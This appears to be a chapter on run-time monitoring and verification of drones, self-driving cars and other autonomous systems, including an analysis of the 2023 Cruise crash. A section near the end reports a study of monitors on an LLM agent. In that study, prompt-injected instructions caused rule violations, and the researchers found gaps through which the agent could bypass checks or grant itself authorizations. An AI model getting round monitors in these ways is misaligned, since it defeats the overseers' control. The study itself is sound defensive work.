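Regression produces the formulas as well as the conditions, by expressing a future cost in terms of the present state. Let d be the energy for the direct flight out and r the energy for the road. The photograph and the flight back take 40 units either way. Before departure, the drone's plan needs d + 40 = 70 units, and the bound for the road is r + 40 = 75.

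When the observed state differs from the predicted one, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain the changed variables. If d rises to 33, the plan costs 73 and the road still costs at least 75, so the drone continues. If d rises to 36, the plan costs 76, and the monitor triggers replanning even though the plan is still valid. If r falls to 28, the bound for the road drops to 68, and the monitor again triggers replanning.

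Some changes affect both the plan and its alternatives. In Fritz and McIlraith's example, an agent plans to buy goods at one of two markets and then learns that it needs more of them. Suppose driving to the first market costs 10 and driving to the second costs 20, while each item costs 5 at the first and 4 at the second. The first market is cheaper for 8 items (50 compared with 52), but the second is cheaper for 12 (68 compared with 70). The monitor detects this by substituting the new quantity into two stored formulas.

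The test can trigger replanning even when the plan is still optimal. It uses only a lower bound on an alternative's value, so the actual value may be higher, and therefore worse, or the alternative may never reach the goal. Only further planning could determine whether the current plan is still optimal, and Fritz and McIlraith doubt that an exact test would be faster than replanning from scratch.

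They compared the method with replanning on nine shopping problems. In each of 2,574 cases, they changed one variable, either multiplying a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 or switching a fact between true and false. The monitor was on average 209 times as fast as replanning and was slower in only 8 cases. In 545 cases, the change did not affect any stored formula.

The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. In the remaining 684, it called for replanning because an alternative might be better, but the old plan was still optimal in 340 of these. It therefore recognized 84% of the plans that were still optimal. In a second domain, involving scheduling, the monitor was about 140 times as fast as replanning.

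The large speed-ups apply only to the check. In 789 of the 2,574 cases, or 31%, the system would have had to replan as well, so the check saved no time there. The tests also changed only one variable at a time. In a real flight, the wind, the battery and the traffic may all differ from the prediction at once, so the monitor would have more formulas to recalculate.

### Requirements that extend over time

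The conditions from regression apply to a single state, when one action ends and the next begins, but some failures only appear over time. If a helicopter picks up a box with an electromagnet, the box may hold for an instant, long enough to pass the check, and then drop off.

Kvarnström and colleagues address this by writing the requirements in temporal logic. The operators F (at some point) and G (always) are the ones used in model checking, but they can now have time limits. With times in seconds, the requirement for picking up a box is

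F[0, 5] G[0, 1] attached.

Within five seconds, a period of at least one second must begin during which the box stays attached.

Another operator, p U q, means that p holds until q becomes true. It can express that the box must stay attached until the helicopter deliberately puts it down. For this purpose, the observed state includes *execution flags*, which record the actions the helicopter is carrying out.

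Some formulas apply throughout a mission, such as one that allows a helicopter to exceed its normal power limit briefly if it then stays within the limit for a set period. Others become active only when a particular action starts.

The software can generate many formulas from the planner's domain model. These can require an action's precondition to hold at the start, its effects to appear before the end, and its duration to stay within limits. The software also finds facts that one action makes true and a later one needs, and monitors them in between. For example, if a helicopter is carrying a box and the box falls off halfway, the software detects this immediately instead of when the helicopter tries to set the box down. Designers mark which conditions to monitor, because some violations are harmless and some observations use a lot of resources or interfere with the mission.

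#### Evaluating a formula during flight

The monitor uses a procedure called *progression*, which processes each state as it arrives. It evaluates the parts of the formula that depend on that state, leaving a formula that the rest of the flight must satisfy. For example, if the speed must always stay below 50 and is currently 45, the same requirement applies to the rest of the flight. If the speed is 52, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a violation immediately.

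The monitor shortens the formula's time limits as states arrive. Suppose the box must be attached within five seconds and the monitor receives one state per second. If the box is not attached in the first state, it must be attached within the next four seconds, then three, and so on. The formula becomes true as soon as a state shows the box attached, or false if time runs out first. Because the monitor needs only the updated formula, it never has to store the whole history of the flight.

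Sensor errors can cause false alarms. If a single reading above the speed limit may be wrong, designers can require only that at least one reading in every interval of, for example, two seconds be within the limit. But a helicopter that was almost always too fast could pass this test. A stricter formula requires that, after any reading above the limit, readings must soon stay within the limit for a whole period. Both formulas take longer to detect a real violation than one that is violated by the first reading above the limit.

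#### Tests on helicopters

Kvarnström and colleagues installed the system on unmanned helicopters. These were modified Yamaha RMAX aircraft, 3.6 m long, with three computers on board (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009, *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*). The planning software ran on one of the computers, which had a 1.4 GHz processor.

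Kvarnström and colleagues measured how many formulas this computer could handle if it received a new state every 100 milliseconds. They used two formulas:

- a fact must never be false for more than one second;
- whenever the fact becomes false, a period of at least one second in which it is true must begin within one second.

Even with the most demanding sequences of states, 5% of the processor's time was enough to monitor 125 copies of the simpler formula or 75 copies of the other. The researchers expect any bottleneck to come from processing the sensor data, which every kind of monitoring has to do.

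The test missions came from a disaster scenario modelled on the 2004 tsunami. In real flights, two helicopters used thermal and colour cameras to search for people. The winch for delivering supplies was still under development, so the researchers tested deliveries in a simulation that used the real flight control software. The simulated boxes could bounce and roll away when dropped, and the researchers could introduce faults.

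When a formula is violated, the system runs a recovery procedure for that formula, updates its model of the world and replans. For example, if a helicopter fails to take off with a loaded carrier, the system reduces the number of boxes it assumes the helicopter can lift.

The tests show that such monitoring is practical on a small onboard computer. Its reliability is harder to judge, because the 2008 paper reports that the monitor detected a variety of failures but not how many it missed or how often it raised false alarms. Engineers are still developing the approach. For example, Schirmer (2026) combines temporal formulas with behavior trees, a common way of dividing a robot's task into smaller ones.

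### Deciding what to observe, and when

Every monitor needs observations, and making them can take energy, time or money. Suppose another aircraft may occupy the landing pad at the drone's base. If the drone learns this at the tower, it can fly to a different pad and use 15 fewer units than if it finds out on arrival. If the chance that the pad is occupied is 10%, asking by radio saves 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 units on average. Asking is worthwhile if it uses 1 unit but not if it uses 2.

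This is the *expected value of information* in Boutilier's model. For a precondition that fails with probability p, it is

p × (v_known − v_unknown),

where v_known is the value of the best alternative plan if the system learns of the failure now, and v_unknown is the value of what it can still do after attempting the action and failing.

The formula assumes a perfect observation and a single opportunity to make it. In practice, the drone can ask before departure, at the tower, or both times. If it will ask at the tower anyway, asking before departure is worthwhile only if the earlier answer allows a much better option, such as postponing the flight. An early answer may also be out of date by the time the drone needs the pad, because an occupied pad can become free again. Answers can also be wrong, so an answer may change the probability that the pad is free without establishing whether it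 is.

Boutilier treats monitoring as a partially observable Markov decision process. The system does not know the true state, so it estimates the probability that each precondition holds and updates it after every observation. At each step, it first decides which preconditions to observe, then whether to continue the plan or switch to the best alternative. The model needs estimates of how often each precondition fails or recovers, how accurate each observation is and how much time or other resources it takes, and how good the alternative plans are at each step.

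Solving this problem exactly is impractical for all but the shortest plans. With n preconditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, up to 2ⁿ choices of what to observe, and up to 2ⁿ possible results. On a 550 MHz computer, the exact solution for a plan with only three steps took 2.7 hours. For another three-step plan, Boutilier stopped the program after 21 hours.

His approximation solves a separate small problem for each precondition, assuming that no other precondition can fail. During execution, the system observes each precondition whose solution calls for observing it, and abandons the plan if any solution calls for abandoning it. Solving the problems, which happens before execution, took about 6 seconds for the three-step plan and about four hours for a plan with 400 steps.

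Treating each precondition separately can make the system too willing to continue. If each of ten preconditions has a 5% chance of having failed, the risk from any one of them may be too small to justify abandoning the plan, but the chance that at least one has failed is 40%. A refined version therefore works backwards from the last action and lowers the value of continuing at each step to allow for later failures.

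Boutilier compared both versions with the exact solution for the three-step plan, using 1,331 combinations of probabilities for the three preconditions. The simple version's decisions were worth 4.9% less than the optimal ones on average and 16.6% less in the worst case, compared with 4.7% and 14.2% for the refined version. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, all of the simple version's decisions were optimal. This is encouraging because a system would normally start a plan only if its preconditions were likely to hold.

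The refinement made a larger difference for a five-step plan. When each precondition had a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, the refined version did nearly 11% better on average than the simple one, and up to 28.5% better. Neither was compared with an exact solution because there wasn't one, so it is unclear how close either came to the optimum. The only comparison with optimal decisions used a single three-step plan, which is weak evidence about plans with hundreds of steps.

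The model also assumes that preconditions fail independently, but a storm could ground the drone, spoil its photograph and fill the landing pad with other aircraft at once. Observing one of these problems would then be evidence of the others, making the observation more valuable than the separate solutions imply. Boutilier expects that the method can be extended to such cases by modelling how the failures depend on one another, but this would require estimating those dependencies too.

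## Verifying new plans and design assumptions during operation

Regression-based monitors check a plan that the drone is already following. When a monitor triggers replanning, the drone may have to act within seconds on a new plan that nobody has reviewed. *Online verification* means proving a new plan safe, against a model, before the system starts it.

Suppose the drone has taken its photograph and is at the tower with 60 units of charge when the operator asks for a photograph of a second tower. Flying there uses 8 units, taking the photograph uses 10 and flying home uses 32, so the drone would land with 10 units, half its reserve. The second tower has a charging pad, so the planner generates a plan to fly there, recharge, take the photograph and return. The pad is usually free, but another aircraft may be on it.

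No check can show that this whole plan will work, because nobody knows whether the pad will be free. The drone can still start it safely. It would arrive with 52 units, and if the pad were occupied, it could fly straight home without recharging and land with exactly 20. The software can therefore accept the flight to the second tower, with flying home as the *fallback plan*. Once the drone can see the pad, the software tries to verify the next part of the plan.

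### Attaching a fallback to every driving plan

Self-driving cars face this problem many times a second, and there are far too many distinct traffic situations to test them all in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) estimates that there are at least 10⁸², even if each speed, position or lane width can take only 20 values.

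Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried an early form of the method on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The later version by Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, adds a safety layer, a program between the car's motion planner and its controller. The planner proposes an intended trajectory (a path with a speed at each moment), assuming that other road users will do what is most likely. The safety layer then works through four steps:

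1. It predicts every position that each other road user could legally reach over the next few seconds, given assumed limits on speed and acceleration.
2. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still avoid all these positions.
3. From that point, it plans a fallback trajectory that avoids them and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following another car at a safe distance.
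4. If this succeeds, it accepts the intended trajectory up to that point, together with the fallback. If not, the car keeps to the last pair that the safety layer accepted.

The predicted regions grow quickly, because another car could be in many more places in five seconds than in one. Few intended trajectories would pass if the safety layer had to verify them to the end, so it verifies only the first part. By the time the car reaches the end of that part, new measurements have usually ruled out most of the other car's predicted positions. A new pair then replaces the old one, and the car never uses the old fallback.

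To plan fallbacks quickly, the safety layer treats braking and steering as two separate convex problems, which have no misleading local minima. Because of this separation, it may fail to find a fallback that requires closely coordinated braking and steering. The layer then intervenes unnecessarily, but this does not make the car unsafe.

The requirement about the final state matters because a collision-free trajectory can still end in a state that leads to a collision. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) compares two ways for a car to overtake another on a two-lane road. Both trajectories last 3.5 seconds and are free of collisions. One ends at 10.3 m/s, and the car can still stop behind the next vehicle. The other ends 2.7 m farther on at 11.1 m/s, and from there the car cannot avoid a crash.

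### The argument for safety and its premises

The proof is by induction over planning cycles. At the start, the car stands still in a safe place, and its fallback is to stay there. Suppose that in some cycle the car has an accepted trajectory with a fallback. If the next check succeeds, the car gets a new trajectory and fallback. If it fails, the car continues with the old ones, and the old fallback is safe whatever other road users legally do. In both cases the car has a safe continuation, so the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

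The argument holds however the planner works, even if the planner is a neural network or is badly wrong. It also holds if the safety layer itself crashes, because a separate memory stores the last accepted pair and the car can carry it out.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the result *legal safety*: the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Somebody else may still run into it. The conclusion also depends on several premises:

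- The car starts in a safe state.
- Its sensors detect every relevant road user on entering their field of view, with errors inside the assumed bounds.
- Other road users stay within the predicted regions.
- The car follows its trajectory closely. Pek and Althoff mention ways to allow for deviations, such as enlarging the obstacles, but do not pursue them.
- The brakes, the steering and the stored fallback work when the car needs them.

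The safety argument does not assume fast computation. If the check takes too long, the car follows its old fallback and probably comes to a stop, which is inconvenient but safe under the same assumptions. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff reduce this inconvenience by first computing a quick, overcautious result from a coarse model, then refining it while time remains.

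The premise about other road users requires the most judgement. Pek and colleagues assume, for example, that vehicles do not reverse in their lane or change into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver. This protects later plans, but the fallback already in memory relied on the broken rule, so the proof briefly does not apply.

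Pedestrians pose the same problem. The legal definition forbids them to cross in front of passing cars, but in one scene that Pek recorded in real traffic, a man looking at his phone stepped into the road. The simulated car slowed down in time because Pek had removed the rule for this man while he was still on the pavement. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove the rule. That program would then be part of the safety case too, because the guarantee would depend on it detecting the man.

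### How large a gap the car needs

A numerical premise can be just as important. A car drives at speed v, takes δ seconds to react and can brake at a. The car ahead drives at speed v_b, and the software assumes that it brakes at no more than a_b. If a_b is at least as large as a, the gap has to be at least

vδ + v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b).

The first term is the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the second is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

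Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The one behind reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the software assumes that the one ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required gap is 4.5 + 18.75 − 14.06, or about 9.2 m. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², it can stop within 11.25 m, and the required gap is 12 m.

Suppose the software assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and keeps a gap of 9.2 m, but that car brakes at 10 m/s². The following car has 20.4 m before it reaches the stopped car, and it travels 4.5 m of that before it starts braking. Braking over the remaining 15.9 m reduces its speed from 15 m/s to 5.8 m/s, so it hits the other car at about 21 km/h. Given its assumptions, the safety layer would have been correct to accept the trajectory, and the induction would contain no mistake.

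Assuming a very high limit avoids this but makes the gaps longer. Other drivers then move into them, and each time the safety layer has to find a new fallback. Pek and colleagues assumed in their evaluation that other vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 8 m/s², while Pek and Althoff assumed a limit of 5 m/s² in their road tests. Many cars can brake harder than that on dry asphalt.

### Simulations and road tests

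Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series car. The obstacles were foam dummies or vehicles that existed only in the car's software, and the car avoided a collision every time.

In one experiment, a malicious planner supplied the intended trajectories, choosing random speeds and swerving from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam vehicle without reacting to it. The safety layer took over at the last safe moment and stopped the car directly in front of the foam vehicle. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the test car, travelling at about 12.5 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three cases.

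This is good evidence that a real car can follow the fallback trajectories and that the computation is fast enough, but weaker evidence about perception and prediction, because the researchers chose how the simulated road users moved. Even if the tests had resembled ordinary traffic, 127 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule of three.

Pek also ran simulations based on recorded city traffic with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. With that planner, the car still turned left at an intersection and passed the crossing pedestrian safely, but the safety layer intervened much more often and at one point braked at 6 m/s². In the pedestrian scene, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner and 6.09 m/s with an ordinary one.

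A safety layer that intervened constantly would be safe but useless. To measure how often the safety layer would have intervened, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17 km route near Munich and ran it on the recordings. It treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended trajectory. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations (98.36%). The published percentages imply the following reasons why it did not verify the other 101.

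| Reason for the failed check | Number | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The solver failed to find a fallback | 14 | no |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

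More than half of the interventions would have been unnecessary, although most of the causes look fixable. The longest unnecessary one would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The failure rate of 1.64% amounts to nearly five failed checks a minute over this 21-minute drive, though several of these belonged to the same incident. The layer never controlled the car on these drives, so the recordings cannot show how other drivers would have responded to its braking.

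Pek also asked 31 people to drive through five dangerous motorway scenarios in a simulator, with ordinary adaptive cruise control and with a version supervised by the safety layer. They reported feeling significantly safer with the supervised version in four of the five scenarios. However, the comparison is biased towards the safety layer because only the supervised version received information about vehicles cutting in.

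### Handing over to a simpler controller

Pek and Althoff's safety layer computes a new fallback for every situation. An older and more general approach, *run-time assurance*, prepares the fallback at design time. A complex controller, which may be impossible to verify, runs the system in normal conditions. A monitor tracks the system's state, and if the system gets too close to danger, a switch transfers control to a simple, thoroughly verified controller. Sha described this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

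The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area, its monitor checks the position twice a second, and the simple controller stops the drone by braking at 4 m/s². The drone may travel 5 m between checks and another 12.5 m while braking, so the monitor must trigger the switch at any position within 17.5 m of the edge. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 2.5 m/s², the drone may need 25 m to stop, and with the same threshold it could overshoot the edge by up to 7.5 m. Verifying the simple controller therefore includes establishing the conditions in which it works.

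ASTM F3269 is a standard for run-time assurance in aircraft. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened its scope in the 2021 edition. It divides the system into the complex function, one or more recovery functions, a switch between them, a safety monitor, and a component that manages the monitor's inputs. The aim is to let developers use complex software without certifying it to the level normally needed for a safety-critical function. Developers then have to concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, and work out when their own aircraft should switch to a recovery function.

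NASA's ICAROUS, a software architecture for small unmanned aircraft, takes a similar approach. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe its second version in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*. Monitors look for approaching conflicts with no-fly zones, other aircraft or the flight plan. When they find one, a decision-making program ignores the mission software, has another program compute a way round the conflict, and then resumes the mission.

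The strength of the evidence differs between the parts:

| Part of ICAROUS | Evidence |
|---|---|
| PolyCARP, which determines whether a point is inside a zone | formally verified algorithms |
| DAIDALUS, which detects conflicts with other aircraft and suggests manoeuvres | formally verified algorithms |
| PLEXIL, the language for the decision-making program | a formal specification of how its programs run |
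| Path planners, including A* and numerical optimization | no proof reported |

ICAROUS can therefore respond to an alarm from a proven monitor with a route that has not been proven safe. A monitor can also suggest a simple manoeuvre, such as a new heading, that is guaranteed to prevent a detected conflict. But this guarantee covers one conflict at a time, and a turn away from another aircraft may lead into a no-fly zone. A proof about an algorithm also does not establish that the sensors give it correct positions. Balachandran and colleagues see the proofs as a way to focus testing on whether such assumptions are realistic.

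In one flight test at NASA's Langley Research Center, the planned route deliberately passed through two road intersections marked as no-fly zones, beyond the operator's line of sight. ICAROUS detected both conflicts and took the aircraft around the intersections. In other tests, it kept the aircraft away from stationary and moving aircraft, protecting a cylinder of airspace 12 m in radius and 100 m high. For safety, the other aircraft flew at different altitudes. They all reported their positions by radio, so the tests did not show whether ICAROUS can avoid an aircraft that doesn't.

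ICAROUS also reacts only to the types of conflict it monitors. Balachandran and colleagues list a battery monitor as future work, so this version would not have detected that the inspection drone was running low on charge.

### Carrying a design-time proof into operation

A design-time proof applies to a real flight only as long as the drone behaves as the model allows. In *ModelPlex* (2014), Mitsch and Platzer show how to generate monitors that check this during operation. They derive each monitor from the verified model by a proof, so nobody has to guess which quantities to watch or which thresholds to use.

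For a simple model, let c be the drone's charge and h the charge it needs to fly home from where it is. In still air, suppose that every ten seconds of outward flight use at most 1 unit and add at most 1 unit to h. The controller decides every ten seconds whether to continue outward, and it may do so only if

c ≥ h + 22.

After ten more seconds, c has fallen by at most 1 and h has risen by at most 1, so c is still at least h + 20. The drone can then turn round and land with its reserve intact. This proves that the rule is safe in the model. ModelPlex provides three kinds of monitor that connect such a proof to a real flight.

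A *controller monitor* checks each command before the drone carries it out, so complicated navigation software does not need to be proved safe. If the software issues a command to continue outward with c = 41.5 and h = 20, the monitor blocks it because the rule requires c to be at least 42.

A *model monitor* compares successive observations. Suppose c is 42 and h is 20, so the drone may continue. A headwind then makes it use 1.3 units in the next ten seconds. This cannot happen in any run of the model, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct but slightly too late, because c is now 40.7 and h is 21, and the drone will land with 19.7 units even if the wind drops at once.

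A *prediction monitor* leaves room for deviations up to a stated size. If the drone may use as much as 1.5 units in ten seconds, the rule becomes c ≥ h + 22.5. Starting from 42.5, the same headwind leaves the drone with 41.2 units, enough to land with 20.2. (This example allows for wind only on the way out. The return flight would need an allowance of its own.)

As long as the model monitor raises no alarm, the observed flight is consistent with the model, so the safety proof applies to it. This holds only if the measurements are accurate.

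ModelPlex deals with physical quantities that change continuously, whereas *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) deals with software that makes decisions in response to events. A model checker can verify such software only together with a model of its environment. If that model allows every conceivable sequence of events, the search may become too large or return counterexamples that could never happen. A more restrictive model makes the result depend on whether its restrictions are accurate.

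They solve this by writing the assumptions once, as a description of which sequences of events may occur, and generating from it both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for use in operation. The monitor therefore checks exactly what the verification assumed. For the drone, the description could state that the charging pad never reports being free while another aircraft is on it. If the monitor observes such a report, the verification no longer covers this flight, although the drone may have behaved correctly and the pad may even be empty by the time it arrives.

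| Monitor | Proved in advance | Checked in operation | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The rule for choosing commands is safe in the model | Does the rule permit this command? | The software is about to break the rule |
| Model monitor | The same | Does the model permit the observed change? | The model does not fit the real flight |
| Prediction monitor | The same, with deviations up to a stated size | Would the drone stay safe despite the largest such deviation? | The drone has to act now, while it still can |
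| Environment assumption monitor | The software makes correct decisions if events follow the description | Do the events follow it? | The proof no longer covers this run |

Someone still has to decide how the system should respond to each alarm. Blocking the command and flying home is a reasonable response to an alarm from a controller monitor. It is less certain to help after an alarm from a model monitor, because the evidence that flying home is safe usually depends on the same model that just failed.

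### Monitoring a language-model agent

Large language models also act through software tools, and similar monitors can check those actions. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, studied a simulated agent that plans military medical evacuations. It chooses landing zones, requests clearances, updates cargo lists and shares casualty records.

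Often no single action breaks a rule, but the combination does. In one scenario, the agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The free text in the amended list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not use the marking. To detect the violation, a monitor has to connect the text, the earlier request and the aircraft's position.

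Kekatos and colleagues therefore divided the rules into three groups:

- *Spatial* rules limit where things may be. A landing zone must be far enough from known threats, and a casualty record must not be able to reach an unauthorized computer through an open data channel.
- *Temporal* rules concern order and timing. A launch requires a recent clearance, and a flight for an urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report.
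- *Semantic* rules concern the content of texts, for instance whether a supposedly anonymous summary still identifies a patient.

Before the agent's tool call takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of the simulated world, checks all the rules there and undoes it. The call takes effect in the actual simulation only if it passes. Like online verification, this tests an action on a model first. But the temporal rules refer only to the past, so the monitor cannot check whether the agent will still be able to complete its mission. The researchers note that the framework cannot express a requirement such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

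They wrote nine scenarios that lead to a violation and nine legitimate ones, and built matching sets for a second agent that plans supply convoys. Both sets gave the same results.

| Monitoring | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate scenarios with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One group of rules | 78% | 0% |
| Two groups of rules | 33% to 56% | 0% |
| Each call checked without memory of earlier ones | 67% | 33% |
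| All three groups, doubtful cases passed to an operator | 11% | 0% |
| All three groups, doubtful cases refused | 0% | 0% |

The agreement between the two agents adds little evidence, because the researchers designed the convoy scenarios as counterparts of the medical ones. Zero successes in nine attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of almost 30%. The researchers therefore generated 400 varied scenarios for each agent. With all three groups of rules, the monitor missed no violation and refused no legitimate scenario, which lowers the upper limit on the rate of each kind of error to about 2%. However, these scenarios came from seven families that the researchers had designed around their own rules.

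The generated scenarios exposed a bug that the handwritten ones had missed. Two parts of the monitor looked up the same authorization under different names, so it rejected all 33 legitimate cases of one type. The reported results are from the corrected version. Checking a call took about 5 microseconds on average, excluding the language model's computing time.

Most of these results do not involve a language model. The scenarios were fixed sequences of calls, and a larger experiment on complete missions used a scripted planner that did not take into account the rules for sharing records. Without the monitor, this planner delivered the casualty record in all 400 missions but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85%. In the other 60 missions, no permitted destination was reachable, so the monitor was correct under the rules to refuse,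 but it had no fallback for delivering the record.

The experiment with a real language model was much smaller, with 12 missions for each condition. It used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. When the input contained a malicious instruction, the agent broke a rule in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none with it. When there was no malicious instruction, the agent broke a rule in 1 mission without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor also made ordinary work harder, refusing an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there was no attack, compared with 2.4 under attack. The experiment shows that the monitor can handle calls from a language model, but it is too small to estimate how often a more capable model would get past the monitor.

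The semantic rules are probably the weakest part, since the monitor only searches texts for words from a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues also looked for ways around the monitor as a whole and found that some tools could cause a restricted effect without passing through the relevant check, and that the agent could grant itself an authorization meant to come from someone else. They corrected both kinds of gap and repeated all the measurements, but do not claim to have found every gap.

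## What run-time validation cannot establish

If monitors can block bad commands and start a fallback, verification in advance may seem unnecessary. Developers could give a machine any planner they like, watch it while it runs and intervene when something goes wrong. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, calls this approach far too popular. The argument for it needs five premises:

1. Someone has specified the condition that matters.
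2. The system can observe whether the condition holds.
3. It detects a violation early enough to act.
4. A safe action still exists at that moment.
5. The monitor and the fallback work correctly.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 bears on all five.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in the city. On the evening of 2 October, a woman crossed a street against the pedestrian signal. She had passed a Cruise taxi's lane and was in the next one when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she lay underneath.

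Most of the details come from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) published with a report by a law firm it had hired. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from the same documents and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

| Seconds before (−) or after the taxi hit the woman | Event | Speed of the taxi |
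|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi sets off again to pull over | up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop | |
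| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m | 0 |

Cruise designed its taxis to pull over as a safety fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose how to respond to each collision based on which other road users were involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the taxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

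### Conditions that nobody specified

The taxi tracked both the woman and the other car. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the car were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other. Koopman quotes Cruise employees who described tracking a pedestrian through such an event as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

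Designers cannot list every such event, for much the same reason that they cannot list every precondition of an action. They may not have to, because a monitor can detect an effect that many causes share. Two checks of this kind worked in the crash. The software no longer reliably recognized the woman as a pedestrian, but it braked because something occupied the road ahead. Later, the taxi stopped because it detected a mismatch between its wheels; otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m. Neither check needed a rule about people thrown by cars. But both came late, because the effects they detected appeared only when harm was imminent or had already begun.

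A general condition is also easier to monitor than to guarantee. Schumann and He give the example of a requirement that the battery voltage not fall below 10 V in any unforeseen circumstances. A monitor can report that the voltage has fallen to 9.9 V, but engineers cannot properly test beforehand that this will never happen, because they would have to test circumstances that nobody has foreseen.

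### Conditions that the system cannot observe

To choose a response, the taxi's software had to determine which side of the vehicle had hit something. It inferred this from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact, mainly with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The woman was so close to the taxi that the relevant lidars could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

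One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The taxi therefore already had useful data, which weakens the usual case for adding sensors.

Koopman argues more convincingly that the taxi should have treated the pedestrian's disappearance from its tracking as a reason not to move, because it had recent evidence that a car had hit her a few feet away. More generally, he argues that after a collision a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear. Under this rule, a vehicle stays stopped when it lacks that information, so it will sometimes wait when nobody is there.

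Other dangers are harder to detect. In slides on crashes involving automated driving, the US road safety agency NHTSA (2026) describes a vehicle that struck road debris, which lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the vehicle drove on. Cameras that face the road cannot see into a wheel well, so a monitor would need a temperature sensor there or some indirect sign, such as a change in how the wheel turns.

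### What a finite run can settle

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor has seen only what has happened so far. Pnueli and Zaks (2006), in *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers*, and Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, examined which properties this can settle. Let u be the finite run observed so far and φ a property of complete runs, which may go on forever. The monitor's verdict is

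- *true* if φ holds however u continues;
- *false* if φ fails however u continues;
- *unknown* otherwise.

The property φ is *monitorable* if every finite run u has some finite continuation after which the verdict is true or false.

| Property | In temporal logic | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery never falls below 20 | G (charge ≥ 20) | no | yes |
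| The drone eventually returns | F home | yes | no |
| The drone returns infinitely often | G F home | no | no |
| The drone returns within 40 minutes | F[0, 40] home | yes | yes |

A single reading of 19 refutes the first property, but the property can't be confirmed while the drone keeps operating, because such a reading may still come. Once a flight has ended, the property is settled for that flight. One return confirms the second property, but even a week's absence doesn't refute it, because the drone could still come back. The "infinitely often" property is not monitorable, meaning that no finite run can confirm or refute it, because the returns could stop or continue after any number of them.

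A monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable property. For example, "the drone eventually returns" is monitorable because a return would prove it true, but if the drone never returns, the verdict stays unknown.

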